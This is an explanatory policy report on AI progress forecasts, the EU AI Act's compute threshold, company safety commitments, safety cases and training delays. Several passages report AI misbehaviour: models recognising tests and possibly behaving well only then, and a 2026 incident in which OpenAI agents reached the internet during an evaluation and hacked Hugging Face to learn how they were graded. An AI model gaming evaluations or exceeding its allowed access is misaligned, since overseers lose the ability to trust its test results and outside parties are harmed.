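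| Progress slows | Scaling still works, but reasoning methods spread poorly to new fields and investors see lower returns | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills |
| Progress continues | Compute and data keep growing, and new methods overcome limits such as poor memory | An expert collaborator on many month-long professional tasks done on a computer |
| Progress accelerates | AI contributes more and more to AI research | Matches or exceeds people at cognitive work |

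The first scenario's description of AI's software ability is already out of date. If progress stalled in 2027, AI would still be able to do much longer tasks than the OECD described, although it might still be unreliable and need help.

Some results on work without a clear right answer fit the second scenario. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. However, a single round of tests can't show how quickly models are overcoming these weaknesses.

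The third scenario could arrive early in software. A working month is about four working weeks, so moving from week-long to month-long tasks would take two more doublings, or about seven months at METR's latest rate and 14 at the older one. But the OECD describes month-long work across many professions, including dealing with other people, and METR's tasks are a poor guide to that.

### AI that speeds up AI research

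The fourth scenario depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. This loop is the largest uncertainty in any forecast for 2030, because a strong one would make progress faster than every trend measured so far.

The 2026 edition cited a pilot survey on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

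Making six years' progress in two means tripling the pace, and the best outside estimate for one company is not much lower. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that its models' abilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in the data behind this estimate, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

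METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used a private version of the same report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

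Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes, so an increase to 100% wouldn't necessarily make research four times faster.

To assess whether the loop will keep accelerating, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The evidence for the first step is now strong. The second is less certain because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out a compute shortage blocking gains almost immediately, but that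 a shortage could still limit gains later. On the third step, recent progress came more easily than Davidson had expected, partly because reinforcement learning worked well, and that may not continue.

### Bias and unpredictability

Most of the survey errors were in the same direction, which counts against the claim that AI progress is unpredictable. If forecasters always expect progress later than it comes, a policymaker can correct for this by expecting it sooner. Todd made roughly this correction during 2025. Early in the year, it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd had corrected this approach by the end of the year and forecast more accurately afterwards.

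The task-length data give a rough test of how much a simple correction could have helped. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that task length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days that year. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, the older trend would have given a forecast of roughly 10 hours for November 2026, and the newer one 25 hours. The reported result was about 40 hours. The newer trend, already visible in August 2025, came much closer, though the comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

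Greenblatt's record is a reason not to correct forecasts too confidently. This well-informed forecaster first expected too much progress and then too little, so a fixed correction would not have fixed both errors. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that models might plausibly reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times.

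The misses are also closer to one large miss than to a dozen independent ones. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all have answers that software can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Its unexpected success could explain most of the errors on all three. Revenue probably rose partly for the same reason. All of this happened within about 18 months.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Few forecasts about dangerous capabilities can be compared with results, but the AI Security Institute expected its Zero Energy network to resist models for much longer than it did. Like the forecasts about mathematics and programming, this one underestimated progress.

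## Evidence from laws and company safety procedures

The EU's AI Act took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules on general-purpose AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those later. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for new general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. OpenAI released its first reasoning model about six weeks after the Act entered into force, so the technology had changed significantly before any of these duties applied.

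A law that is slow to pass can still work if it leaves room for later changes. The AI Act leaves some, and its rule on training compute shows how much that helps.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP) has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

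Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in

t = log 10 / log r

years. That is 3.3 years if efficiency doubles annually, 2.1 years if it triples and 1.3 years if it improves sixfold, which roughly covers the range of current estimates. After that, a developer could build a model with the capability without crossing the threshold. Even the slowest case takes no longer than the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force. The example assumes that efficiency gains apply fully to the capability in question, which they may not.

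A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. If the compute for leading models grows 5x a year, a model that was at the frontier when it crossed the threshold will have a tenth of the leading models' compute about 17 months later.

The law accounts for both problems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, and may add benchmarks and other indicators. It can make these changes by delegated act, without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

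In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, the figure negotiators had agreed in December 2023. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would have made the largest training runs roughly 35 to 65 times larger over that period. The Commission may have had good reason not to change the threshold, because it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. It should rise as models grow if it is meant to single out the most advanced ones, but it should fall as efficiency improves if it is meant to catch a particular danger, since a model that can help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model exists.

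### Ord's argument about inference scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord described a different way around the threshold in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). With inference scaling, training compute no longer shows how capable a model can become. Ord offers a rule of thumb, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

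Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. To match a model at the EU's threshold, it would need about 27 times the usual inference compute. Few users could afford a 10,000-fold increase for every query, but someone might pay for it on a few important tasks.

Ord notes that many methods of inference scaling stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, so an old model may be unable to use a budget that large. But developers were quickly raising these limits. OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

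The argument has held up only in part. Ord wrote in February 2025, amid reports that larger training runs were bringing disappointing gains, and explored a future in which training compute stalled near GPT-4's level. Training compute has kept growing since, so the leading companies' largest models still easily cross the EU's threshold. The reinforcement learning used to make a reasoning model also counts, because the threshold applies to cumulative training compute. The threshold still misses smaller models whose users run them with large amounts of compute.

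One fix Ord suggests is a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from extra inference compute. This would cover more of the intended models but complicate the rule. Counting inference compute directly would be harder still, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

There is still a good case for keeping the threshold as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test, and a regulator can compare the estimate with the developer's chips and electricity use. The threshold also spares the great majority of developers extra duties. If it covers a harmless model, the developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If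 it misses a dangerous model, the mistake is harder to correct, because the Commission has to notice the danger before it can designate the model.

This flexibility also has a drawback. *Regulating Uncertainty*, by the legal scholar Carey (2025), argues that the Act builds uncertainty into law instead of resolving it, because it uses "systemic risk" more as a placeholder for what nobody knows about these models than as a concrete threshold for intervention. The criticism is fair from a developer's point of view, but a precise definition written in 2023 would probably have become outdated sooner.

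### If-then commitments

Companies can change their own rules much faster than a legislature can. Many of those rules are if-then commitments, promises to apply a stated safeguard once a model shows a stated capability. For example, a developer may promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a commitment eases the evidence dilemma because the company chooses the safeguard early but applies it only if tests show it is needed.

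The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which vary in strength. At their highest risk levels, OpenAI's framework called for halting further development until safeguards met a set standard, and Meta's called for stopping development. Microsoft's required further review and mitigation. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which are easy for outsiders to check but may be poor measures of real danger.

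Some of these commitments have worked. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies did not wait for proof of danger, which is about as good a response to the dilemma as a voluntary system can produce. But they also kept the models on sale, and nobody has shown that a company would respond the same way if its commitment required it to stop development.

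Four weaknesses in these commitments showed up at Anthropic during 2026, partly because it published more about its procedures than most companies do.

Tests can become too easy to show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security researcher, notes that models scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research that the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic then has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and judgements can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also says that the company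 recently updated its policy's threshold for automated AI research. A threshold does not tightly bind a company that can rewrite it as its models approach it, although thresholds sometimes need correcting.

Models can recognise when they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and was concerned that this awareness weakened the company's tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass such tests. Anthropic accepts that this awareness may be more common than it believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

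Safeguards can also fail or be unfinished when a model needs them. The same blog post reports that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous chemical and biological content. A commitment to a safeguard does little to reduce risk if nobody checks that the safeguard is running.

A company can also withdraw the promise. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged that the third version of Anthropic's policy had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, including strict biological safeguards and support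 for California's AI law. Those costs are real, but the steps don't replace a promise to stop. The International AI Safety Report asked for rules flexible enough to survive technological change, whereas Anthropic relaxed a rule in the name of flexibility.

### Evidence of safety before release

The other approach requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so that missing evidence delays the release. This usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

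A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that it has no tendency to cause one, or that safeguards would stop it. In its August report, Anthropic used all three arguments to address the risk of serious harm from a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic called severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

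In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe because it can't do something, its developer needs a new argument once a later model can, and METR found the existing evidence on alignment far from adequate to support such an argument.

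The timing makes this worse, because the review came out 97 days after mid-July, the date of the models that the report covered. At METR's latest estimate of the trend, the length of tasks AI can complete nearly doubles in that time, so a review can be accurate about the models it covers but out of date by the time it is published.

Voluntary access also limits what outsiders can establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for its November assessment of Anthropic's research, but published it with heavy redactions. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate reason.

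Outside review has still improved the evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A rule requiring such reviews would extend them to companies that do not volunteer.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model because its safeguards were not good enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the announcement came in a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November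 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve alignment and the security protecting its models from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that it delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small largely because Anthropic continued its other research during the six weeks.

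A waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. Under this rule, a company has to wait after developing a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the rule would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

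| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
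| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with every model and directly slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock explain that it still doesn't delay progress by years, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

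These figures all come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and they are very uncertain. Lifland also favours a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement to slow down, so his standard for a useful delay is higher than most people's. By these estimates, one company's pause gives governments hardly any extra time. But Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained the model, and six weeks of work might achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

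### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", think governments have much longer than this. They argue that most harm and benefit come from using AI, and that use spreads far more slowly than capabilities improve. Before a hospital can rely on a new model for diagnoses, for example, it has to test the model, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them, quotes their claim that "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already exist in highly consequential tasks. If so, regulators can watch how people use AI in each field and adapt as they have with earlier technologies.

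Their view fits the economic record well, since forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now have been right. It would also explain why hurried rules are risky, because a legislator who responds to every new benchmark result will regulate many uses of AI that never happen.

The AI Futures Project replied that some very influential users of AI don't behave like hospitals, citing a major website that had just released an untested update. Its larger disagreement is about the technology, because it expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, producing models that make current assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant.

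An incident in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the slow-adoption view than either reply. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The agents did this during testing, so how quickly customers adopt new products made no difference. It also makes little difference to criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval to use a model. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about slow adoption in medicine, law and most of the economy, but their argument is much less reassuring about cyberattacks and what happens inside AI companies.

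### How much evidence to demand

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. With AI, the companies that a rule would restrict also hold much of the evidence that might justify it. If governments wait for proof before regulating, those companies have a reason not to look for it.

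The comparison has limits because researchers already had strong evidence about smoking by the mid-1960s, while some of the gravest risks from AI concern systems that don't exist yet. People who ask for more evidence of AI risks may be sincere when that evidence is missing.

People who worry about entrenchment also have a strong case. Once a rule exists, companies build departments to comply with it and officials learn to measure what it requires. An ineffective safeguard may then survive because removing it looks reckless, while people assume the problem is under control. The EU's threshold is a mild example. The Commission had the power to change it and a stated reason to do so, but left it the same while training runs grew much larger.

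This objection is much weaker against rules that require developers to report information. If a law mandates a particular filter, developers must keep using it even if it proves useless, whereas a law requiring incident reports wastes only some staff time if nobody learns anything from them. Casper and co-authors therefore argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and set out 15 goals for laws of this kind. Legislators could use what they learn to write stricter rules later, or to decide that they don't need any.

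California's SB 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risk assessment and serious incidents. The 2026 edition said it was too early to tell whether such requirements change what companies do. Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, mandatory testing by government or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Lifland supports all three but doubts that anyone can decide which models to block without making contested judgement calls.

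In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a danger in moving to audits too quickly, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and so auditors have no established standard to apply. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather companies published the underlying evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards. The redactions in METR's November report show how far voluntary disclosure falls short of that. A legal duty to disclose could settle in advance which information a company may withhold.

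Waiting periods could also help, if they are long enough, by giving outsiders time to study a model before it contributes to its successor. METR published its October review 97 days after the date of the models it covered, so a 90-day wait would have ended a week before the review came out.
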